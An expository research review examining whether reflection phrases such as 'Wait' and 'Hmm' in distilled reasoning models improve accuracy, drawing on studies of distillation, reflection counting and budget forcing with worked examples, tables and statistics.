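# Whether backtracking and self-verification phrases in distilled reasoning models do functional work

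## What are reflection phrases, and how does a distilled model acquire them?

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. The trace often contains reflection phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "let me double-check", after which the model re-examines something it has already written. Many smaller reasoning models acquired this habit through distillation, in which developers train a model to reproduce the traces of a stronger one. It is an open question whether the phrases and the re-examination that follows them make distilled models more accurate, or whether they are mostly a style copied from the training data.

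In a made-up example trace, a model has to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. So the answer should be 33 + 19 = 52. Wait, does 100 count as a multiple of 5 here? No, the question says below 100, so 19 is right and the total stays at 52. Hmm, but 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5, so I have counted it twice. The same goes for 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That is six too many, and 52 − 6 = 46. The answer is 46.

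"Wait" and "Hmm" are reflection markers, words that signal a check or a change of course. The passage that follows, in which the model goes back over earlier work, is a reflection. A passage can be a reflection without a marker. The number 52 is a candidate answer, which the model states in the trace before committing to a final answer.

After "Wait", the model checks a step without abandoning it, which is self-verification. This is also a confirmatory reflection, meaning only that the candidate answer stays the same, and here that answer is wrong. After "Hmm", the model abandons the plain sum and returns to the two lists of multiples, which is backtracking. This is also a corrective reflection because it replaces a wrong candidate with the right one.

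The argument in this trace would still hold without "Wait" and "Hmm", but the answer would stay at 52 without the sentences about 15 and the other double-counted numbers. "Wait" and "Hmm" may still have affected what the model wrote next, because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. We can't tell from reading the trace whether the model would have noticed the double counting without first writing "Hmm".

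### From teacher to student

Distillation starts with a teacher that already writes long traces. The most common teacher in this literature is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and how it was trained is relevant to what its students copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning (RL) alone. In RL, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. DeepSeek rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, but did not score the reasoning in between. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek calls this the "aha moment", after an intermediate version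 that interrupted a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

So in R1-Zero the word at least spread under some pressure towards right answers. The pressure was blunt, though. For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts and compared the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

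Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and every token in the attempt shares that score. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that if a marker sometimes precedes a useful check, training therefore reinforces it wherever it appears in a successful trace, including places where there was no error to catch.

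The teacher model, R1, was trained with a greater mix of methods than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning. It then applied RL, followed by more fine-tuning and more RL. Some of the "Hmm" in R1's traces may come more from those examples than from any reward.

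Next, the developers have the teacher write traces for a large set of questions, and they usually discard some of the traces. For R1's own fine-tuning, DeepSeek generated candidate answers and kept the best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the full set at about 800,000 samples, including non-reasoning material. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the small models acquired R1's reasoning patterns through the fine-tuning dataset.

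Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, filtered much harder. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They dropped questions with technical or formatting faults, which left 51,581, and then those that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. Their final set had 1,000 questions. They took 384 straight from the larger pool, out of datasets they trusted, and drew the rest from the 24,496, sampling across 50 subject domains and favouring long traces. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the final set correct, but they kept the wrong traces because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, did no filtering. They took one R1 trace for each of 920 old AIME problems and kept them all, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers.

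None of these filters tests whether a particular "wait" helped produce the answer. A trace with ten pointless checks and a good answer passes as easily as one whose only check corrected a mistake, and preferring long traces may even increase the share with pointless checks.

Then comes the training itself. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's trace. The student reads the question and the trace so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and pays a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

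$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this sum. Where the teacher wrote "Wait", the word adds 4.6 to the sum if the student gave it a 1% chance and 0.7 if the student gave it a 50% chance. A word that the student almost never writes therefore starts with a high loss, and training strongly raises its probability. The sum has no term for whether the check that follows achieved anything, so a "Wait" before an idle check of whether 100 is below 100 counts exactly as much as one before the discovery of an error, and the student is trained to copy both.

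The student may learn more than an empty tic. The training loss also includes the tokens that follow "Wait", so the student is trained to write the check as well as to announce it. And if R1 tends to write "Wait" after slips, a student that picks up on the signs of a slip will have a lower loss than one that writes the word at random. Imitation can therefore produce reflection phrases that do functional work, but it doesn't require them to.

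### Which models are distilled

Developers distil because it works well on small models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that DeepSeek found its distilled models did better than small models trained with the same RL as R1. As a result, many open models have learned to reason by copying, and a handful of them appear in almost every experiment on reflection.

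The clearest cases are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a family of Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the 32B version (32 billion parameters) used only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 examples. They distilled their own model, s1-32B, from the 1,000 Gemini traces just described, starting with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of Qwen that already follows instructions. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, because they say Instruct models have typically been through RL already.

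Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models also count as distilled, with larger Qwen3 models as their teachers. But Kou and colleagues list Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as trained with fine-tuning followed by RL, so a behavior found in either model may not be due to imitation alone.

QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, is not distilled in this sense. The Qwen team started from a "cold-start" checkpoint and then applied RL with rewards for correct outcomes. QwQ-32B was therefore probably trained on reasoning traces before RL, but the team has never released the cold-start data, so outsiders can't check where the traces came from. Zero-RL models, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo, are even further from distillation. Their developers applied RL directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on traces. These models matter here mainly as a comparison with distilled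 models of the same size, because no teacher supplied their vocabulary.

### Where the word comes from

If the habit comes from the teacher's text, it should appear in models trained on traces but not in others. Kou and colleagues tested this on 120 released or final models. They had each model solve problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and counted how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens of output.

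Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from bases that did not use the word, and 13 of the models adopted it. The median rate across all 14 was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. Of 18 zero-RL runs from bases that did not use the word, 17 stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and the median was zero. Accuracy still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across those 18 runs, so failed RL does not explain the low rates.

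The two exceptions are OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. NVIDIA fine-tuned the first on the output of a later R1 version, yet it writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It hedges by opening sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The second writes "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after RL training, mostly in genuine self-corrections at the start of a sentence. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in its base model, because Alibaba's pretraining for Qwen3 included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic text. The same recipe on the 14B base model led to a rate of 0.04.

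The two counts use different thresholds. A trace-trained model counts as adopting the word if it writes it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while a zero-RL model counts as staying without it if it writes it less than 0.05 times. The contrast hardly depends on this choice. If 0.05 is the threshold for both groups, Nemotron counts as an adopter, and the result is 14 of 14 trace-trained models against 1 of 18 zero-RL models. If 0.5 is the threshold, the result is 13 of 14 against none of 18. The trace-trained group is also broader than distillation proper, since it includes QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and several Qwen3 models that had RL after their fine-tuning. But the models with fine-tuning alone behave the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, OpenThinker-7B 4.05 times and Bespoke-Stratos-7B 3.19 times, and the models they started from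 hardly ever wrote it.

One family of models lets the arrival of the word be dated within a single history. The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints from every stage of training. Through pretraining the model writes "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on selected data that in this case included thinking traces, the rate is 4.03. No RL had taken place by then. When the developers afterwards ran zero-RL on this base, the rate went from about 5 to about 12.7, so RL can multiply a word that is already there. (It doesn't always. Kou and colleagues' own RL recipe, on the same base, left the rate flat or slightly lower.)

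That also suggests a less dramatic interpretation of the "aha moment" in R1-Zero, a zero-RL model that did come to write "wait" often. Hu and colleagues mention, as one possible explanation, earlier findings that large base models produce reflective keywords before any RL. R1-Zero may have amplified a pattern its base model had learned from pretraining text.

All this evidence is observational, as Kou and colleagues say. The models differ in data and recipe as well as in whether they were trained on reasoning traces, and for most of them no one has run the same training with "wait" removed. Still, the counts leave little doubt that a distilled model's "wait" comes from its training text.

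### Copying the teacher's vocabulary

The imitation goes well beyond one word. Hu and colleagues compared four models on the AIME 2024 problems: their student, its teacher R1, the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model from the same base. They sorted words into three lists: "anthropomorphic" tokens (such as "wait", "hmm", "okay", "hold on", "perhaps", "maybe" and "mistake"), logical connectors (such as "but", "however", "therefore" and "alternatively"), and ordinary mathematical vocabulary (such as "define", "substitute" and "simplify").

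The student's word frequencies resemble R1's, especially on the first two lists, while those of DAPO-32B, the zero-RL model, resemble the base model's. "Wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which usually signals a change of approach, are common in the student's output and nearly absent from DAPO-32B's. The two models use mathematical vocabulary about equally often. Hu and colleagues show these results in bar charts without measuring the similarity, so it is hard to say exactly how closely the student matches R1. But the differences they describe, between words used often and words almost never used, are large enough to see in the charts.

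"Verify" and "check" are in the mathematical list, where the two models hardly differ overall. They differ sharply in their use of words that express doubt or conversational hesitation. Copying either R1's style or its way of reasoning would produce this difference, because R1 signals most of its changes of course with these words.

The student picked up these phrases from only 920 traces, which it went through five times. In a side experiment by Kou and colleagues, 64 short traces were enough to get a 1.5B model to write "wait". A habit that transfers with so little data may be superficial. But training on the same 920 traces also raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 61.2%, so it changed more than the student's vocabulary.

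A distilled model also seems to use "wait" more often on harder problems. Kou and colleagues found that the 7B R1-Distill model writes it 6.04 times per 1,000 tokens on AIME 2025 problems and 3.37 times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model acquired some sensitivity to difficulty along with the word, although it still writes "wait" often on easy problems.

### The same base with and without the word

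If "wait" were necessary for good reasoning, models that never write it should do worse. The cleanest place to look is a set of models that share one starting point, Qwen2.5-32B, and differ in what happened next. These are the figures from Kou and colleagues:

| Model | Training after Qwen2.5-32B | "wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's traces | 3.25 | 89.5% |
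| QwQ-32B | cold start, then RL | 4.42 | 89.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | below 0.01 | 91.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | zero-RL | below 0.01 | 76.4% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" 4 times in almost 2.4 million tokens. The R1-distilled model writes it nearly two thousand times as often and scores no higher. A 32B model can therefore reach about 90% on this test while almost never writing the word, so good mathematical reasoning doesn't need it. DAPO probably scored low because its training set contained only whole-number answers. Hu and colleagues found that it turned correct fractions into integers at the last moment.

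This does not show that the word does nothing in the distilled model. First, the 1.9-point lead is so small that the comparison shows at most that the two models are about equal. Kou and colleagues used 200 problems, so the gap is about four problems. They also capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the score of the model that writes longer responses. DeepSeek reports 94.3% for the distilled model, a figure that Muennighoff and colleagues quote.

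The two models were also trained differently. The distilled model learned from 800,000 samples of another model's writing, while Open-Reasoner-Zero practised on tens of thousands of problems and was rewarded for each right answer. They may have reached 90% accuracy in different ways, so their similar scores don't show that reflection phrases do nothing in the distilled model. Testing that requires comparing the same model with and without the phrases.

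MATH-500 is also easy for models of this class, which can hide differences between them. Hu and colleagues compared their own distilled student with Open-Reasoner-Zero on harder tests too. The student led by 93.8% to 90.7% on MATH-500, 61.2% to 41.9% on AIME 2024, 50.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, and 34.6% to 20.9% on the February 2025 round of HMMT, another high-school competition. The wider gaps on the harder tests don't establish that the reflective style helps once problems get hard, which is roughly what Hu and colleagues conclude. As with MATH-500, the two models' training differs in many ways besides the presence of "wait", and the student also writes longer traces on the AIME and HMMT problems.

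The other difficulty is that the number of times a model writes "wait" doesn't measure how often it checks its work. A model can go back over its work without using R1's phrases. Hu and colleagues print an Open-Reasoner-Zero trace in which step 36 begins "Going back to the coordinates and distance". They also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged 4,230 tokens on MATH-500, against the distilled student's 4,239, so it was not rushing to the answer. A model can also write "wait" without checking anything. In the final OLMo-3 zero-RL model, Kou and colleagues found sentences such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restate a value that was already correct.

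Hu and colleagues tried to count reflection directly by having GPT-4o mark each place in a response where a model reflected on its own progress or errors. On AIME 2024, it marked 7.64 places per response in the distilled student and markedly fewer in the zero-RL models. This counts against the idea that zero-RL models reflect just as much but in different words. However, the instructions gave "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as an example of reflection, so GPT-4o may have overcounted it in traces written in R1's style. Another reason for caution is that when Kou and colleagues compared two model judges with human labels, one judge was wrong about whether revisions became more or less common over a zero-RL run.

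### Three separate claims

Much of the disagreement over reflection phrases comes from treating three claims as if they were one.

The first is that writing the word "Wait" itself changes what the model does next, and thereby its accuracy. In the invented trace, the model would have missed the double counting without "Hmm". Researchers test this by preventing the model from writing chosen markers at all, which is called suppression, or by adding the word where the model did not write it, as Kou and colleagues also tried.

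Another claim is that the passage affects the answer. On this view, the sentences about 15, 30 and 45 matter, whatever word opens them. This can be true while the claim about the word is false, if the model would have run the same check after "But" or after nothing. "Wait" would then be stylistic residue, wording from the teacher with no effect on the student's answers, even though the reflection itself does affect them. Researchers can test this by checking whether candidate answers change across a reflection, or by regenerating the trace many times from a given sentence to see which answers it reaches.

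The remaining claim is that training on reflective passages makes a student model a better reasoner. This could be true even if every reflection the trained student writes has no effect on its answers. Traces with more reflection contain more worked mathematics per question, and a student might learn from them to get things right the first time. The only way to test this is to change the training data and train again. If banning "wait" in a finished model doesn't lower accuracy, that is evidence that the word isn't needed. It is weaker evidence that the reflective passages aren't needed, since the model may keep checking in other words, and it doesn't show what those passages taught the model during training.

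## How often does a reflection change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models' answers before and after each reflection and found that the answer seldom changed. More than 90% of the reflections they counted were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. Even so, the models' final answers were right 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than their first ones.

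The 90% figure does not prove that reflection mostly serves no function, given what the method counts.

### How the counting works

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each model on five mathematics benchmarks. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 30 in AIME 2025, four at each of the 83 AMC problems, and one at each of the 675 problems in Olympiad Bench and the 500 in MATH-500.

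The study classes four of the models as distilled: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It classes the other four (MiMo-7B-RL, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small-2506 and DeepSeek-R1-0528) as RL-trained. The two R1-Distill models provide the most reliable evidence about imitation, since Qwen3-8B may also have had some RL training.

A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read every trace line by line. It worked out what quantity the problem asks for and recorded each line that gave this quantity, or that left only a trivial step such as reducing a fraction. A rule-based checker marked each of these candidate answers as right (T) or wrong (F). Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, which is a narrow definition, because it ignores everything the model writes before its first candidate.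 They sort these reflections into five types:

| Type | Answer before | Answer after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T→T | right | right | confirmatory |
| F→F (same) | wrong | the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| F→T | wrong | right | corrective |
| F→F (different) | wrong | another wrong answer | none |
| T→F | right | wrong | none |

If each sentence of the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 were on its own line, the extractor would record 52, then 52 again after the check about 100, then 46 after the model finds the double counting, and 46 again at "The answer is 46." That makes three reflections: F→F (same), F→T and T→T. In the last, the model repeats its answer without re-examining it, but this counts as a confirmatory reflection because the extractor is instructed to record every restatement. Nobody knows how much of the 90% consists of such repetitions.

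Human readers checked 426 candidate answers extracted from 100 traces and judged 94% of the extractions correct. Kang and colleagues also tried two extractor models with two prompts each, and all four versions put the first candidate at similar points in the traces. But the readers only judged candidates that the extractor had found, so the 94% doesn't show how many it missed. If it missed a wrong first answer, a later, corrected answer would be treated as the first, and the correction would not be counted.

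### What reflection added in each model

These are the results averaged over the five benchmarks. The last three columns follow from the averages that Kang and colleagues publish.

| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain in points | Gain as share of first-answer errors | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 8% | 15% |
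| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | distilled | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 19% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | distilled | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 8% | 25% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 11% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | RL | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 15% | 21% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | RL | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | RL | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 14% | 30% |

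(In their text, Kang and colleagues put the share of tokens after the first answer at 16.8% to 47.8%. The averages in their appendix give 15% to 41%, perhaps because they averaged in a different way.)

The distilled models gain about as many points as the RL-trained ones. The two R1-Distill models look worse when the gain is measured as a share of wrong first answers. They fix a net 7% or 8% of these, while the RL-trained models fix a net 11% to 17%. I would not attribute the difference to distillation on this evidence.

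A larger share of a weaker model's errors comes from problems it cannot solve at all, and checking will not fix those. Qwen3-8B, which the study also classes as distilled, repairs 19%.

The R1-Distill models also spend the smallest share of their tokens after the first answer. Whatever vocabulary they copied from R1, they don't review finished answers at greater length than RL-trained models do. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a higher share, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens across five models, but it counts from the first step where the model's trial answer matches its final answer.

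### How a rare event can add three points

The "under 2%" figure is a share of reflections, while the "3 points of accuracy" figure is a share of traces, and a trace usually contains several reflections.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 traces and its first answer is right in 600 of them. After reflection, 630 final answers are right. Reflection has added 3 points, and it has repaired a net 30 of the 400 errors, or 7.5%. Now suppose each trace states four candidate answers, so that it contains three reflections, and that 45 reflections in total turn a wrong answer right while 15 turn a right answer wrong:

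$$\frac{45}{3000} = 1.5\% \text{ of reflections are corrective}, \qquad \frac{45-15}{1000} = 3 \text{ points of accuracy}$$

The 90% figure alone tells us little about how well a model corrects its mistakes. Suppose a perfect checker also starts with 600 right answers, but repairs all 400 errors at the first reflection and never breaks a right answer. Of its 3,000 reflections, 400 would be corrective and the other 2,600, or 87%, would be confirmatory. If its first answers were right 80% of the time, as they are for several of the models above, the confirmatory share would be 93%. On this measure, a model that caught all its mistakes would therefore look much like the models that Kang and colleagues studied.

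A better measure is how often a reflection that starts from a wrong answer ends with a right one. Kang and colleagues report this only for student models they fine-tuned themselves, where the figure was about 4% to 6%. This low rate is stronger evidence against reflection than the 90% figure, and so is the performance of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which starts with a wrong answer in more than a third of cases and fixes few of them. Many of its confirmatory reflections must therefore be confirming mistakes.

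### Right answers that turn wrong

In the illustration, only the difference between 45 and 15 affects accuracy. A model that repaired 130 answers and broke 100 would gain the same 3 points, while doing far more with its reflections, both good and bad. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which studies models that revise an answer in a separate round, writes the general rule as

$$\Delta = \frac{\#(W \to C) - \#(C \to W)}{N}$$

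where $W \to C$ is a wrong answer made correct, $C \to W$ is the reverse, and $N$ is the number of questions. The better a model already is, the more it stands to lose. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gets 89.1% of its first answers right, so if reflection spoiled just 3% of those, it would have to repair about a quarter of the wrong ones to break even.

The gains that Kang and colleagues report are already net of this damage. All eight models gain on average, although R1-Distill-Qwen-7B loses 1.2 points on AIME 2024. However, *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that as solutions grew longer, R1-Distill-1.5B and QwQ, which is not a distilled model, turned right answers wrong more often than they turned wrong ones right.

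Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further and argue that the first solution in a trace is usually the best. They compared it with the later solutions in the same trace, excluding cases where both were right. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, the first was right and the later ones wrong in 18.3% of the remaining cases, while the reverse held in 4.3%. The corresponding figures were 16.7% and 6.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 18.8% and 5.8% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

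This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that the 7B model gained 1.6 points on that benchmark, and with another result in *FoE*. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 43.3%. If its last solution had always become its final answer, the percentages above would put the accuracy of its first solutions at about 52%, and discarding the later ones should have raised accuracy by about 8 points. When Jiang and colleagues cut off the later solutions, accuracy went from 43.3% to 43.2%. The model probably often produces a wrong alternative without adopting it. The later solutions are less reliable, but the comparison of solutions doesn't show that they make the final answer less accurate.

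### Reflection on easy and hard problems

Kang and colleagues found that models checked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect. On MATH-500, the easiest of their benchmarks, the first candidate answer came early in the trace and the models went on to state many more, an average of 5.6 per trace across the eight models, compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different method in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They split traces into steps at the line breaks and had GPT-5 label each step as reflective or not. MATH-500 had the highest proportion of reflective steps in all four of their models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

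Whether this counts as "more reflection" depends on how reflection is measured. All eight models in *First Try Matters* wrote fewer tokens after their first answer on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the counts were 444 and 1,116. It also stated fewer candidate answers on MATH-500 (2.5 against 3.5), so for this model the finding holds only when reflection is measured as a share of the trace. The models check less on easy problems, but their solutions shrink even more than their checks do.

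This also helps explain why the 7B R1-Distill model writes "wait" more often per 1,000 tokens on AIME 2025 than on grade-school problems, as Kou and colleagues found. On a hard problem, many of those words probably come before the model has an answer to confirm.

Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Their figures for the two R1-Distill models suggest something more favourable:

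| Benchmark | Qwen-7B, first to final answer | Qwen-7B, tokens after first answer | Llama-8B, first to final answer | Llama-8B, tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.8% to 35.4% | 10% | 33.1% to 34.3% | 11% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% to 52.1% | 13% | 52.5% to 53.3% | 12% |
| Olympiad Bench | 59.0% to 64.3% | 23% | 60.7% to 67.4% | 23% |
| AMC | 76.4% to 79.2% | 17% | 81.0% to 81.6% | 22% |
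| MATH-500 | 85.2% to 90.8% | 25% | 84.4% to 89.0% | 35% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model corrected a net 38% of its wrong first answers and the Llama model 29%. On AIME 2025, both corrected about 2%. So reflection takes up the largest share of these models' traces on the benchmark where it fixes the largest share of errors. That makes sense if most mistakes on easy problems are slips, which rechecking can catch, while most mistakes on hard problems come from not knowing how to solve them.

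Some of the MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench gains may not be real, however. Answers on these two sets can be fractions or longer expressions, whereas AIME answers are always whole numbers, so the extractor is more likely to record a correct first answer in a form the checker rejects. If the same answer later appeared in a cleaner form, it would count as a correction.

Difficulty may also be a poor guide to when a model reflects. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question, often without writing it down, and reflects too much when its reasoning then leads to a different answer. If so, an easy problem that prompts a wrong first guess could trigger more reflection than a hard one that prompts no guess.

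### The part of the trace before the first answer

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes 85% of its tokens before it states any candidate answer, and 90% on AIME 2025. The answer-change count ignores all of this text. If the model in the invented trace had fixed the problem with 15 before adding 33 and 19, it would have stated only the right answer, 46, and the method would have recorded a correct first answer and no correction. "First-answer accuracy" therefore includes any gain from backtracking before that answer, so it shouldn't be treated as the accuracy of a model that doesn't reflect.

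Long and colleagues cover part of this gap because they looked for reflection anywhere in the trace. They divide it into rechecks, which verify an earlier result, and rethinks, in which the model drops a plan or tries another approach. Rethinks are close to what this report calls backtracking. Of 1,000 reflective steps, a human expert labelled 518 as rethinks, 428 as rechecks that found no error, and 54 as rechecks that corrected one. More than half of the sample therefore fits neither "confirmatory" nor "corrective", and Long and colleagues did not measure how often those changes of approach helped.

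Their results for rechecks resemble those of Kang and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, 85% to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory, depending on the benchmark, and the other three models also made far more unnecessary rechecks than necessary ones. GPT-5 assigned these labels and agreed with the human expert on 88.7% of the sample.

This figure also depends on the unit being judged. GPT-5 judged one line at a time, so a check that runs over four lines and finds the mistake in the last could add three lines to the confirmatory total and only one to the corrective. Long and colleagues also built a collection of about 10,000 rechecks in which GPT-5 judged the whole episode, with the text around it, and roughly 30% of these had found an error or corrected a result. The collection used different problems (older AIME and AMC questions) and excluded unclear cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.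 Still, the gap between 5–15% and 30% is too wide for either to be quoted as the rate at which checks succeed.

### Checks that find nothing

Even with a correct count of confirmatory reflections, we would not know how many were wasted. In the illustration, 45 of the 3,000 reflections repaired an answer. To skip only the useless ones, the model would have to identify the wrong answers beforehand, and it would then have little need to check. The value of a check depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, and how many tokens it uses. The chance that the answer is wrong falls with each sound check that finds no error, so a fourth confirmation of the same sum is much harder to justify than the first.

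Comparing answers before and after a passage also can't show what the model would have answered without the passage. Finding that out requires an intervention. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that the count attributes to reflection. For this model at least, the count seems to be about right on the size of the effect of the text after the first answer.

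Whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began a recheck, at any point in its trace, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. They left its changes of approach alone. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 66.66% to 64.21%, with a drop on each. The loss is small, but it came from suppressing rechecks, which mostly appear to change nothing.

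## What happens when a distilled model is made to reflect more?

Where Long and colleagues made a distilled model recheck less, other researchers have forced models to go on reasoning after they tried to stop.

Comparing a model's long traces with its short ones can't settle whether extra reflection helps, because a model tends to write more when its attempt is going badly. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1-32B, a student model they had trained on 1,000 Gemini traces, on the AIME 2024 problems. They resampled each solution until its trace came in under a length limit. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. On one question they inspected, the short trace went straight to the right approach while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suspect that short traces are mostly those that were on the right track from the start. If so, backtracking is a sign that an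 attempt is going badly, and measuring its effect requires adding it from outside.

### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special token that separates the reasoning from the final answer. Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with s1-32B in January 2025, blocks that token when the model is about to write it and appends "Wait" instead. The model then continues as if it had written "Wait" itself. The experimenter can repeat this any number of times. Budget forcing can also shorten a trace by inserting the end token early, which makes the model give its best answer so far.

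In the paper's showcase example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter, misses one of the two r's near the end, counts 2 and tries to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, spells the word out again and finds 3.

Budget forcing adds reflection only at the end of a trace, when the model has usually stated an answer already. It therefore tests extra checking of a finished answer and provides little evidence about backtracking in the middle of a solution. On AIME 2024, s1-32B started with 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so the extra checking could correct at most 15 answers and make at most 15 wrong.

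### Two problems out of thirty

The best-known result is a rise from 50% to 57% on AIME 2024. The fuller results below include s1.1, a second student that Muennighoff and colleagues trained in the same way on the same questions, but with traces from R1. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The numbers in brackets are counts of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

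| Model and number of forced "Wait"s | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Right out of 758 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, none | 50.0% (15) | 26.7% (8) | 92.6% (463) | 56.6% (112) | 598 |
| s1-32B, one | 53.3% (16) | 30.0% (9) | 92.8% (464) | 59.6% (118) | 607 |
| s1-32B, two | 53.3% (16) | 33.3% (10) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) | 609 |
| s1-32B, four | 56.7% (17) | 36.7% (11) | 92.2% (461) | 58.6% (116) | 605 |
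| s1.1, none | 56.7% (17) | 50.0% (15) | 94.4% (472) | 60.6% (120) | 624 |
| s1.1, one | 56.7% (17) | 50.0% (15) | 95.4% (477) | 62.6% (124) | 633 |
| s1.1, two | 56.7% (17) | 50.0% (15) | 95.4% (477) | 63.6% (126) | 635 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the famous rise is from 15 right answers to 17. If we treat the 30 problems as a sample of all the problems of this kind that an examiner might set, the standard error of a 50% score is

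$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 32% to 68%. The difference between two independent scores of this size has a standard error of about 13 points, almost twice the rise.

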